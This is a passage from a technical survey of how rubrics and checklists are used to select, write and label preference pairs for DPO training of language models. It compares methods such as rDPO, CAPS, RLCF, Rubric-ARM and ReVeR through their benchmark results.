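For each model, the more accurate judge produced the better DPO result, but across models, a larger gain in accuracy did not bring a larger gain from DPO. C2 improved the Qwen3 judge's accuracy by 3.8 points and the Tulu 3 judge's by 3.3, but the extra gain on AlpacaEval was 2.7 points for Qwen3 and 6.0 for Tulu 3. Kawabata and Sugawara suggest that Qwen3's earlier training had made its responses less varied. The candidates for each pair would then be much alike, so judging them more accurately would help less.

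## Using criteria to select pairs and to write them

Criteria can change what a model learns without changing any labels, because a builder can use them to choose pairs or write the responses.

### Selecting from a model's own responses

In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used checklists to select training pairs for a model that answers questions about images. Strong reasoning models write a checklist for each image and question. Each item has a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3, and is either essential to a sound response or additional. The model being trained then generates 32 responses to each question. A judge model scores each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on every item, doing this three times and keeping the median. A response's total score is the weighted sum of its item scores.

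The method, called rDPO, picks pairs by five rules:

1. The chosen response gets full credit on the essential items, apart from at most one half credit.
2. The rejected response fails an essential item, or gets only half credit on at least two.
3. The score gap reaches a set minimum.
4. Of the pairs that remain for a prompt, the four with the widest gaps go into the dataset.
5. No response appears in more than two pairs.

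In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the probability that a marble drawn at random is not red. The correct probability earns 3 points, and the correct total number of marbles and number of non-red marbles earn 1 point each. One response gets all three right and scores 5, while another gets only the total right and scores 1. The minimum gap of 5 that Yu and colleagues used in one experiment would exclude this pair, even though only one answer is right. Because the weighted sum isn't divided by the total weight, a fixed minimum favours prompts with long checklists.

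Yu and colleagues compared filtering by rubric with filtering by outcome. They applied both filters to responses from the same starting model and used the same training recipe. The three tests cover diagrams, charts and multi-step reasoning about images.

| Training | AI2D | ChartQA | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.10 | 82.32 | 77.00 | 81.14 |
| DPO, filtered by outcome | 78.53 | 75.48 | 73.45 | 75.82 |
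| DPO, filtered by rubric | 85.95 | 83.02 | 79.11 | 82.69 |

An outcome filter typically sorts responses by whether the final answer is right, so it accepts lucky guesses. If a question has four options and the model is guessing, about 8 of its 32 responses will be right by chance. Any of those can become the chosen response, and DPO then makes its faulty reasoning more likely. Such responses score lower on a checklist that covers the intermediate steps, so they are seldom the chosen response in the pairs with the widest score gaps.

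Lucky guesses explain why outcome filtering might help less, but they probably don't fully explain a loss of five points on tests of final answers. The right and wrong responses may also have differed systematically in length or format, for example, though the experiment doesn't establish whether they did. Chen and colleagues conclude from this result that the filter mattered more than the amount of data, but that follows only if both filters left similar numbers of pairs on similar prompts. The checklists also contain reference answers from stronger models, some of them based on human annotations, so the rubric filter may have benefited from better knowledge as well as finer criteria.

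A second experiment shows which of the rules did the work. Here Yu and colleagues wanted concise responses and tested the model on their own broad benchmark. The starting model scored 59.48, but only 52.36 when told to be concise. Training with rDPO raised the concise version to 61.01. They then changed one rule at a time:

| Pair selection | Score |
|---|---|
| All five rules | 61.01 |
| Random pairs above the minimum gap, instead of the widest | 60.76 |
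| Narrowest pairs above the minimum gap | 59.96 |
| No limit on reusing a response | 59.34 |
| No rules about essential items | 58.36 |

Dropping the rules about essential items lowered performance by 2.65 points, while choosing random pairs instead of those with the widest score gap lowered it by only 0.25. The criteria that separated the two responses mattered more than the size of the total gap, and a single overall score doesn't identify those criteria.

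### How wide the gap should be

Other evidence favours wide gaps more strongly. Besides the selection rules described earlier, Melikidze and colleagues tested two methods that predict the quality of each response and send only two per prompt to the judge, aiming for one strong and one weak. These methods raised the four-benchmark average by 0.127 and 0.120, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs beat models trained on 60,000 random ones.

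Two methods designed to find the best responses did much worse, with gains of only 0.023 and 0.016. They often paired two strong answers, so the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one and the pair was less useful for training.

A study called AIR, covered later, found that moderate gaps can work better than the widest ones. A wide gap in the average score can hide a small or reversed gap on the criterion that matters, which may be why pairing the best response with the worst lowered IFEval scores in the earlier comparison. A builder who cares about one criterion can require a gap on that criterion. A checklist experiment in the next section keeps only the 40% of pairs with the widest gap on any single item.

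### Filtering out doubtful labels

Dataset builders can also drop pairs whose labels look wrong. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five open DPO datasets against a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a dataset of code, possibly because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot.

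When a reward model disagrees with a preference label, either could be wrong. Suppose the reward model is right about 85% of pairs, and its errors are independent of errors in the labels. If it agrees with 75% of the labels, then about 86% of the labels are correct. Keeping only the pairs on which both agree raises label accuracy to 97%, but about half of the discarded pairs had correct labels. If the labels and the reward model both favour long responses, their errors are not independent, and filtering makes the bias worse.

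Djuhera and colleagues used this check to build a new dataset from all five sources. Their first version kept a pair only if the prompt was well written, the reward model's ranking matched the label, and the chosen response scored fairly high. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. The second version added 20,000 pairs, mostly mathematics and code. The rest had information-seeking or reasoning prompts of only average quality.

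| Dataset | Llama, 14 tests | Qwen, 14 tests | Llama, IFEval | Qwen, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 | 80.35 | 78.04 |
| First version | 54.16 | 60.48 | 79.38 | 77.28 |
| Second version | 56.04 | 62.05 | 81.13 | 79.88 |

The first filter barely helped the Llama model and made both models worse at following instructions. It had removed a large share of the information-seeking and reasoning prompts. Putting pairs back raised both models' averages by more than the filter had. A quality filter can unintentionally change the mix of tasks, and a rubric filter could do the same if some kinds of prompt rarely produce a clear gap between responses. The final lead over TuluDPO overstates the effect of filtering because it also reflects the use of five sources.

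### Why one difference is easier to learn from

Selection can only use responses that already exist. If a model meets a criterion in 1% of its responses, there is only a 28% chance that at least one of 32 responses will meet it. Writing responses to specification avoids this problem and lets the builder control how they differ.

That control is valuable because two sampled responses usually differ in many ways. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a preferred answer that cites primary sources, explains them more clearly and is longer. The label doesn't show which of these three differences the model should learn.

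A simple model makes the problem exact. Suppose that a response's reward is a weighted sum of features $f_k$, such as citations, clarity and length, and that the label is always correct. Then the label implies only

$$\sum_k w_k\,\big(f_k(y_w)-f_k(y_l)\big)>0$$

If the responses differ in only one feature, the label determines whether that feature's weight is positive or negative. If the chosen response has more citations, is clearer and is longer, the label rules out only the case where all three weights are negative, leaving seven of the eight possible combinations of signs. If the implicit reward is a weighted sum of these features, a DPO step on this pair changes each weight in proportion to the difference in its feature, so all three weights increase.

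As with the labelling errors in the previous section, more data helps only if the irrelevant differences are random. Suppose the chosen response has better citations in all of 10,000 pairs, and early in training each pair pushes the model one unit towards each feature that distinguishes the chosen response. If length varies at random, the pushes towards longer and shorter responses mostly cancel, typically leaving about 100 units in one direction, compared with 10,000 for citations. If the chosen response is longer in 70% of pairs, 4,000 units remain in favour of length.

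An edited pair also limits which part of the text training acts on. Suppose both responses begin with $c$ and end with $d$, but the chosen one has $a$ in the middle and the rejected one has $b$. The difference between their log-probabilities is

$$\big[\log\pi(a\mid c)-\log\pi(b\mid c)\big]+\big[\log\pi(d\mid c,a)-\log\pi(d\mid c,b)\big]$$

The shared opening cancels out. If the ending follows about equally well from either version, the second bracket is small and training acts mainly on the edit.

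In the hotel example from the first section, training on A over B reinforces A's overlong summary. Someone could instead shorten the summary and use the revised response as the chosen one and the original A as the rejected one. The ten reviews are then identical in both responses and cancel out in the loss, so the model trains only on the difference between the summaries.

### Revising the passages that readers dislike

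In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people mark what was wrong with a response and then had a model fix it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote two long answers to each question about a supplied document. Annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in each answer and ticked reasons from a list, such as factual errors or needless repetition. They also chose the better answer overall. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

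The same Llama model then revised each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right and writing out the whole answer at each step. If a check on the amount of changed text found several edits in one step, the model had to redo the sequence. An answer with four disliked passages therefore has five versions, which form four pairs of consecutive versions. In each pair, the later version is chosen and the earlier one rejected. The 277 annotated answers produced 1,303 pairs.

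CH-Wang and colleagues trained models on several kinds of pair and compared the models' answers to new questions. The table gives the models' Elo scores, which are ratings based on wins and losses.

| Rejected and chosen response | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Two sampled answers, ordinary A/B verdict | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
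| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final version | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighbouring versions, random sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighbouring versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Human judges rated the best model 169 points above the one trained on A/B verdicts, equivalent to winning about 73% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. The 95% interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points, because the humans made only 263 comparisons. The AI judge made 2,898 and found a larger gap. The initial supervised fine-tuning on the final versions doesn't explain the lead of the models trained on edits, because a model given only that fine-tuning scored slightly below the starting model.

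These results support revision more clearly than pairs with a single difference. With 277 pairs each, neighbouring versions did about as well as pairs of original and final answers, which differ in several places. The differences in both kinds of pair came from faults that a reader had identified, whereas two sampled answers can differ in ways that nobody cares about.

Variety also seems to matter. Training on pairs with only the first edit worked much worse than training on the sample of neighbouring versions, although both have one edit per pair. The model edited from left to right, so the first edit always fixed the earliest fault, and those pairs contained few examples of how to improve the middle or end of an answer.

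Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers when they marked passages and gave an overall verdict, 9% more than the 419 seconds they spent on the verdict alone. This extra time produced a model 169 Elo points stronger, which is more informative than the time per training pair. The full procedure yields 10.4 training pairs on average, counting the verdict, so each takes about 44 seconds instead of 419. That ratio exaggerates the benefit, since increasing the number of edited pairs from 277 to 1,303 added only 14 Elo points with human judges. The percentage of extra time would probably be higher for short responses, because much of the time here went on reading a difficult question and two long answers.

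### When an edit is too narrow for DPO

The gains from edited pairs came from APO-down, a loss related to DPO, rather than from standard DPO. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses on each kind of pair and kept whichever did best on validation data. That was APO-down for all the edited pairs and DPO for the A/B verdicts. When they used DPO on neighbouring versions, training sometimes broke down completely.

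One likely reason is that a narrow edit concentrates the whole margin in a few tokens. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 2 requires a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios. Two unrelated responses of 300 tokens each can produce this with an average change in log-probability of 0.03 per token. If the responses differ in only five tokens each, the average change in those tokens must be 2, which multiplies or divides each token's probability by about 7.

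The old and new wording may also be so similar that training against the old wording makes the new wording less likely. CH-Wang and colleagues cite this effect, called likelihood displacement, as a reason DPO can fail on similar pairs. They add that a half-revised answer may be inconsistent in style or purpose, and so could be worse overall than the version before it. Pairing the original with the final version avoids that problem and scored nearly as well.

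Narrow edits can suit programming tasks, where a correction may be both small and easy to verify. The section on code describes pairs built from debugging steps. Narrow edits are less suited to fixing the structure of an argument, which may require changes throughout the response.

### Writing responses to a target score

In *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, Gallego (2025) generates new responses to form pairs rather than scoring existing ones. A strong "teacher" model receives a task, a rubric and a target score, and writes a response meant to earn that score. Repeating this with a different target score produces the second response in the pair. The requested scores determine the labels, so no judge has to compare the responses.

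Each pair of responses produces two training examples, each with an added condition $s$ that describes the kind of response wanted. For a rubric about formality, the condition in one example is formal writing, and the formal response is labelled as chosen. In the other, the condition is informal writing and the labels are reversed. Because the conditions differ, the model can learn both preferences, whereas opposite labels on an identical prompt would hold the implicit reward margin near zero, as explained earlier. Users can then switch between the two preferences without retraining the model.

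Reversing the labels also partly protects against unwanted patterns. Every response is chosen once and rejected once, so if the formal responses happen to be longer, the dataset doesn't reward length overall. It may still teach the model to write longer responses when asked for formality. The labels also depend on how reliably the teacher hits its target score. A teacher that aims for a moderate score may produce an excellent response, or one that is bad in ways the rubric doesn't mention. A builder can guard against this by having a separate judge score the responses before training.

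### Checking that the criterion explains the preference

Wang and colleagues check both whether a criterion matters for a prompt and whether it accounts for the difference within a pair. Their method, CAPS, starts from a criterion and has a model write prompts where it might be relevant. Several models then generate 20 responses per prompt. A judge scores each response from 1 to 10 twice, once for how well it meets the criterion and once for general quality without seeing the criterion.

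The first check divides the responses into those that meet the criterion (above 7) and those that don't (below 7), and compares the general scores of the two groups:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean of those that meet it}-\text{mean of those that don't}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

CAPS keeps prompts with $d$ between 0.5 and 2. If one group has general scores of 7, 8 and 9 and the other has 6, 7 and 8, the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation is 1, so $d$ is 1 and the prompt passes. A criterion about citing sources would probably fall below the lower limit on a request for a poem, because meeting it wouldn't improve the response. The upper limit removes prompts where the difference is too obvious and those where the scores barely vary within each group.

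The second check looks at a single pair. Let $\Delta_A$ be the gap on the criterion and $\Delta_B$ the gap in general quality, both of which must be positive. CAPS calculates an attribution ratio and keeps pairs where it is at least 0.6:

$$\text{AR}=\frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A,\Delta_B)}$$

In one medical example, the question is which drug for high triglycerides is safe for a patient worried about muscle damage. The chosen response recommends omega-3 fatty acids, while the rejected one recommends fenofibrate, which can damage muscle. Their general scores are close, at 8 and 6, but their criterion scores are 9 and 1. The gap is therefore 8 on the criterion and 2 in general quality, and the ratio is 1. A pair with gaps of 2 on the criterion and 4 in general quality would have a ratio of 0.5 and drop out, since something else must explain much of the difference.

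CAPS then ranks the surviving pairs by $\text{AR}\times\Delta_B$, which simplifies to the smaller of the two gaps. A pair ranks highly only if the responses differ clearly on both scores. But a high ratio doesn't prove that the criterion caused the general preference. If both gaps are 4 but half of the general gap comes from length, the ratio is still 1. CAPS produces pairs that differ on a known criterion but may well differ in other respects too.

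### How much the checks add

Wang and colleagues used CAPS to make 20,000 general-purpose pairs and compared them with 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. Training Qwen3-8B with DPO on the CAPS pairs gave higher scores on IFEval (86.3% against 84.5%), length-controlled AlpacaEval (68.6% against 66.5%) and a creative writing test (74.5 against 59.0). The comparison changes several things at once. Larger models helped write the CAPS responses, and the criteria came from the HelpSteer3 pairs, so CAPS also drew on that human feedback.

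A better test holds the pool of responses fixed and changes only how pairs are selected. The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B on IFBench, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, and on PLawBench, which uses rubrics to grade Chinese legal tasks. For the PLawBench test, a separate set of pairs was used, with criteria taken from Chinese statutes.

| Pair selection | IFBench | PLawBench |
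|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 25.67 | 41.29 |
| Random | 29.67 | 33.39 |
| General quality scores only | 31.67 | 42.49 |
| Criterion scores only | 31.00 | 44.10 |
| Both, with the two checks | 35.00 | 47.89 |

Neither the general scores nor the criterion scores were clearly better on their own. Using both together scored more than 3 points higher on each test than the better of the two alone. This suggests that criteria work best here when combined with a general score. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each result comes from a single training run and the IFBench scores are imprecise. Those scores are all multiples of a third of a point, which implies about 300 prompts and a standard error of nearly 3 points.

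The gain was smaller when Wang and colleagues limited the feedback available to CAPS. With criteria from only 5,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, the model trained on 6,500 CAPS pairs scored 32.33 on IFBench, compared with 30.33 for 5,000 original pairs and 31.33 for 10,000. Increasing the number of CAPS pairs to 13,000 brought no improvement. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on responses from two larger models, which lowered its IFBench score to 24.33 and 23.33. Imitating stronger models therefore doesn't explain the gain, although this control used supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO.

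The checks are also wasteful. For the medical version, models wrote 896,320 responses and the judge made about 5.4 million calls to produce roughly 2,000 pairs. The estimated cost was $1,600 to $1,900, or less than a dollar per pair. Qwen3-8B scored 45.30 on HealthBench after training on these pairs, against 45.19 with the 35,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. Removing the first check lowered the score to 44.81, and removing the second lowered it to 44.62, so neither made much difference in this domain.

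### Responses that the model would never write

Pairs written to fit a criterion can contain responses very unlike what the model would produce. Suppose the model's own responses typically have a log-probability of about −120, and a deliberately bad response has −400. If training lowers the bad response to −420 and leaves the chosen one unchanged, the margin reaches 2 with $\beta$ at 0.1. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the model would almost never have written the bad response. Training may still teach something useful if the same fault occurs in more ordinary responses, but the lower loss isn't evidence that it has.

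Yu and colleagues saw related problems when they trained their model on pairs that other researchers had collected for a different family of models. Standard DPO converged slowly. Fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses first, then using the result as the reference model for DPO, gave the lowest loss and the most accurate ranking of the training pairs. However, these results only measure training progress, and a model can fit its pairs well without giving better answers.

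Artificially weak rejected responses can also work surprisingly well. Melikidze and colleagues tested a method that always takes the chosen response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. With DPO, it gave the largest average gain of any selection method, 0.137, without using a judge or a rubric. It did much worse with two other preference losses, and a reward model trained on its pairs improved far less than one trained on random pairs. They attribute this to a lack of variety, since every pair contrasts the same two models.

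The span experiment avoids much of this risk because the model being trained writes the revisions itself, with help from the reader's comments. The chosen responses are better than the model's usual ones, but it could probably still generate them on its own. CAPS draws on a pool of models, so it lacks this safeguard. Before training, a builder can compare the average log-probability per token of the written responses with that of the model's own, and rewrite any that are far less likely.

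## Instruction tasks: experiments where checklists gave better models

Checklist labels have worked best on requests that contain several explicit requirements. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with DPO on labels from five sources. They call their method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), although the training step is ordinary DPO.

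### How RLCF makes its pairs

The prompts are 130,000 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots. RLCF turns them into preference pairs as follows:

1. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, respond to each request. Their responses vary widely in quality.
2. A Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters reads these responses and writes a checklist of the ways a response could fail. It gives each item a weight from 0 to 100.
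3. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two new responses.
4. The 72-billion-parameter model scores both responses from 0 to 100 on every item. It does this 25 times, and RLCF takes the mean.
5. If a short program can check an item exactly, RLCF averages the program's verdict (0 or 100) with the judge's score.
6. The response with the higher weighted mean becomes the chosen one. RLCF keeps the 40% of pairs with the widest gap on any single item, which would be about 52,000 pairs.

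The programs make up for language models' known weakness at counting letters and words. Suppose a request asks for the word "harbour" three times, and the judge gives both responses 80 on that item. If only one response passes the program, the item scores become 90 and 40. This 50-point gap also makes the pair likely to be kept in the final selection.

Viswanathan and colleagues define an acceptable response as one that meets every item on the checklist. The weighted mean is a looser standard, so a chosen response may still break a requirement.

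### Results on requests with explicit requirements

The comparison uses four other sources of labels. The first is a holistic judge, the same 72-billion-parameter model, which again gives 25 scores from 0 to 100 but rates the response as a whole. The second is a fixed rubric, for which this model scores the response from 1 to 5 on each of UltraFeedback's four aspects and the scores are averaged. The other two are the existing reward models Skywork, which outputs a single learned score, and ArmoRM, which combines several learned objectives.

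| Source of labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench, soft | FollowBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 71.4 |
| Holistic judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 70.3 |
| Fixed rubric | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | – |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 69.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 70.4 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 75.3 |

The IFEval column averages four versions of the score. The table omits the fixed rubric's hard FollowBench rate because the published average, 72.6, doesn't match the results for the five difficulty levels, which average 70.1.

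Only the checklist labels improved the model on every test. The IFEval gain of 1.3 points is weak evidence, since a score on 541 prompts has a standard error of nearly 2 points. Viswanathan and colleagues also attribute slight differences on this test to noise. The gains of 6.0 points on InFoBench and 3.9 points on FollowBench's hard satisfaction rate are more convincing, but ArmoRM did almost as well as the checklist on InFoBench.

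The comparison with the holistic judge is the most direct, because the judge model, the scale and the number of samples are the same. The checklist model scored 8.0 points higher on InFoBench and 5.0 higher on the hard FollowBench rate, while training on holistic labels made the model slightly worse. Only the checklist method used programs, but they account for less than half of the FollowBench difference. Without them, RLCF still reached 73.8, 3.5 points above the model trained on holistic labels.

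One of the paper's examples shows how an overall score can fail. The request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. The holistic judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a response full of fragments from other languages, so its scores couldn't be used to choose which response to train towards. When the same model used the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.0.

A fixed rubric has a different weakness, in that it can give a missed requirement too little weight. Only one of its four aspects concerns the instruction, so missing a requirement might lower that score from 5 to 4 and the mean by just 0.25. Slightly higher scores on the other three aspects could easily outweigh that drop. A checklist for the same request gives the requirement its own item and weight.

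The checklist model also learned from the judgements of a much larger model, but imitating that model's responses doesn't explain the gain. Supervised fine-tuning on those responses lowered IFEval to about 70 and InFoBench to 73.5.

### Results on general chat

Checklists had no such advantage on the two holistic tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The corrected columns adjust for style on Arena-Hard and for length on AlpacaEval.

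| Source of labels | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Holistic judge | 51.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| Fixed rubric | 52.8 | 47.9 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| Skywork | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 50.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Checklist | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

Skywork did best in every column. Its AlpacaEval win rate before the correction for length was 44.8%, against 36.2% for the checklist. After the correction, even the fixed rubric scored higher than the checklist. The checklist model improved on its starting point in all four columns, but someone who mainly wants a pleasant general assistant would have done better with Skywork's labels.

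This pattern fits the earlier point about benchmarks resembling training labels. The checklist did best on InFoBench and FollowBench, while a reward model trained on overall preferences did best on the holistic tests. The results on IFEval and Arena-Hard suggest that the checklist's benefit extends a little beyond checklist-style tests.

### Which checklists helped, and with what

A simpler way to get a checklist is to show a model the request and ask it to list the requirements. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a second model on checklists made this way. This model matched the main model on InFoBench (84.3), but scored only 72.8 on the hard FollowBench rate. Its four IFEval scores average 75.8, which is below the starting model's average, although the paper reports 76.9. Most of the benefit outside InFoBench therefore depended on writing the checklist after seeing how responses fail.

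When Viswanathan and colleagues inspected checklists for 50 requests, those based on failures scored 90 for keeping each item to a single requirement, while the simpler ones scored 68. GPT-4o rated both kinds at about 99 on this measure, so the difference in quality is uncertain. Another possible reason is that the simpler checklists mostly repeat the request, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned to follow, so a list of actual failures gives it more new information.

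FollowBench sorts its prompts by type of constraint, and the largest gain was on content constraints, which narrow what the answer must discuss. One example is a question about how strong economic data might affect the Federal Reserve's interest rate decision, with the requirement that the answer consider inflation over the same period. The checklist model met every constraint on 66.4% of these prompts, up from 60.0%, while Skywork's labels lowered the figure to 52.8%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists teach the model to attend to the whole instruction.

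That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from few prompts. All the content scores are multiples of 0.8, which implies 125 prompts. The gain is therefore eight prompts, and the standard error is about 4 points. The score also dropped to 55.2% when RLCF ran without programs, which is odd because the programs check only format and syntax. Both differences may be partly due to chance.

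A model that can't yet follow instructions may gain more from good examples than from checklist labels. On Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, RLCF raised the hard FollowBench rate from 38.8% to 51.7%, while supervised fine-tuning on WildChat conversations raised it to 55.8%.

### Selection, missing comparisons and cost

Pair selection also differed between the methods. For the reward models, Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs with the widest gap in total reward. For the checklist method, they selected pairs by the widest gap on a single item. They describe no selection step for the holistic judge or the fixed rubric.

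A further test suggests that this difference mattered little. With 20% or 40% of the checklist pairs discarded, selecting the rest by the gap in the weighted mean worked almost as well as selecting them by the gap on one item. The benefit of the checklist therefore seems to come from better labels. Keeping only the 10% of pairs with the widest gaps sharply reduced performance under both rules. Pairs with wide gaps may be useful, but a dataset made up only of them leaves out the harder comparisons.

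More importantly, none of the five sources compared the responses in the training pairs side by side in this experiment. The holistic judge scored each response separately. The reward models had learned from earlier preference data, but no person compared these responses. The results support checklists over overall scores from the same judge, but leave open whether checklists would beat careful pairwise comparisons of the same responses.

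Labelling also took far more compute than training. Scoring the dataset took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 736 GPU-hours, while each DPO run took about 3 hours on the same hardware. RLCF then discards 60% of the scored pairs.

The number of samples is the easiest thing to cut. If the judge's random errors are independent, averaging 25 scores reduces them to 20% of their original size, and averaging 5 reduces them to 45%. Using 5 samples took 40 hours and worked about as well as 25 on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, using fewer samples made the gains less consistent, particularly for constraints on content and situation. The extra scores therefore seem to help most with requirements that are hard to judge.

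### Judges that compare two responses using a rubric

Checklist items can also guide a choice between two responses, and in *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called Rubric-RM to use them this way. To make the training data, they had a language model read preferred and rejected responses to a prompt and write a rubric explaining the difference. The rubric contained "hard rules", which came from explicit requirements, and "principles", which described broader qualities such as sound reasoning. The model then judged the pair again using the rubric, and the researchers kept the rubric only if the verdict matched the original preference.

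Rubric-RM consists of two fine-tuned models with eight billion parameters each. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other uses it to choose between two responses.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, developed this into Rubric-ARM. They use reinforcement learning to train the judge and then the rubric writer in repeated turns, keeping one fixed while training the other. Both models receive a reward when the final verdict matches the known preference. To label DPO pairs, they use Rubric-ARM to judge two responses in both orders and discard the pair if the verdict changes.

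Both groups used DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the iterative runs, the updated model writes new responses, the judge labels them, and training repeats. The Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval scores are corrected for style and length.

| Source of labels | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 53.1 | 41.3 |
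| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 59.5 | 42.5 |
| RLCF, iterative | 79.5 | 81.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 |
| Rubric-RM, iterative | 79.4 | 83.3 | 56.7 | 42.0 |
| Rubric-ARM, iterative | 80.8 | 85.0 | 58.9 | 44.0 |

Rubric-ARM matched or beat Skywork on general chat while keeping the advantage on explicit instructions. A rubric that includes broad principles may therefore avoid RLCF's weakness on AlpacaEval. The pairwise verdict may also help, since it can capture differences that item scores miss.

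However, the figures for Skywork and the single round of RLCF come from Viswanathan and colleagues' paper, and the training recipes differ. RLCF used two passes through the data and batches of 1,024 pairs, while Liu and colleagues used one pass, batches of 64 and a small additional loss that trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. A lead over Skywork in this table could come from the recipe as much as from the rubric.

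Scores for the same model also vary between papers. When Liu and colleagues tested the published RLCF model on InFoBench, it scored 81.5 instead of the reported 84.1. Most of the gaps in the InFoBench column are no larger than this difference. The Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM papers also report different IFBench scores for the same Rubric-RM model, 30.3 and 33.7.

Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on HealthBench, a medical test that grades answers against rubrics written by experts. The starting model scored 21.6. DPO raised this to 22.5 with labels from ArmoRM, which uses no written rubric, and to 22.7 with labels from RM-R1, a judge that reasons at length before choosing. Labels from Rubric-RM raised it to 23.8. The lead is small, and it may come partly from subject knowledge rather than the use of criteria, because this version of Rubric-RM had trained on rubrics for scientific subjects.

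### A judge that scores separately and runs code

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, returned to scoring each response on its own. Their system, ReVeR, reasons about the instruction and writes hard rules and principles before seeing any response. A judge then marks each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle from 0 to 100, and it can run Python programs to check anything countable. If $h(y)$ is the number of hard rules that a response meets and $g(y)$ is its mean score on the principles, the aggregate score is

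$$S(y)=h(y)+\frac{g(y)}{101}$$

This is the earlier lexicographic score with $M=101$, divided by 101.

In one test, the task was to write a college recommendation that contains the letter p at least 15 times. Neither response named a college, but response A had 16 p's and response B had 13. ReVeR counted the p's with a program and preferred A in all six runs. Rubric-ARM had generated the same rule, but it judged by reading and preferred B in all three repeats, whichever response came first.

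For DPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each prompt. ReVeR scored each response twice, and Liu and Wang paired the best response with the worst. They divided each score by the highest possible score and kept a pair only if the two results differed by more than 0.05. When there are four hard rules and two responses tie on all of them, their mean principle scores must differ by about 25 points for the pair to qualify. The pairwise judges picked the best and worst responses through a series of comparisons.

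Liu and Wang also trained models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The basic version of ReVeR learned to write rubrics by imitating a stronger model, and the tuned version was trained further with reinforcement learning so that its rubrics better predict preferences. MulDimIF is another test of how well models follow instructions with constraints. The Arena-Hard scores include the correction for style.

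| Training and judge | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.0 | 33.7 | 51.7 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| DPO, Rubric-RM | 78.9 | 35.0 | 54.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| DPO, Rubric-ARM | 80.3 | 34.0 | 54.4 | 53.4 | 55.5 |
| DPO, ReVeR (basic) | 81.7 | 36.7 | 58.7 | 54.8 | 57.9 |
| DPO, ReVeR (tuned) | 82.3 | 36.4 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| GRPO, Rubric-RM | 80.0 | 34.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 55.1 |
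| GRPO, Rubric-ARM | 73.8 | 35.4 | 39.3 | 55.6 | 51.8 |
| GRPO, ReVeR (basic) | 81.1 | 34.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 56.6 |
| GRPO, ReVeR (tuned) | 80.9 | 37.8 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 57.4 |

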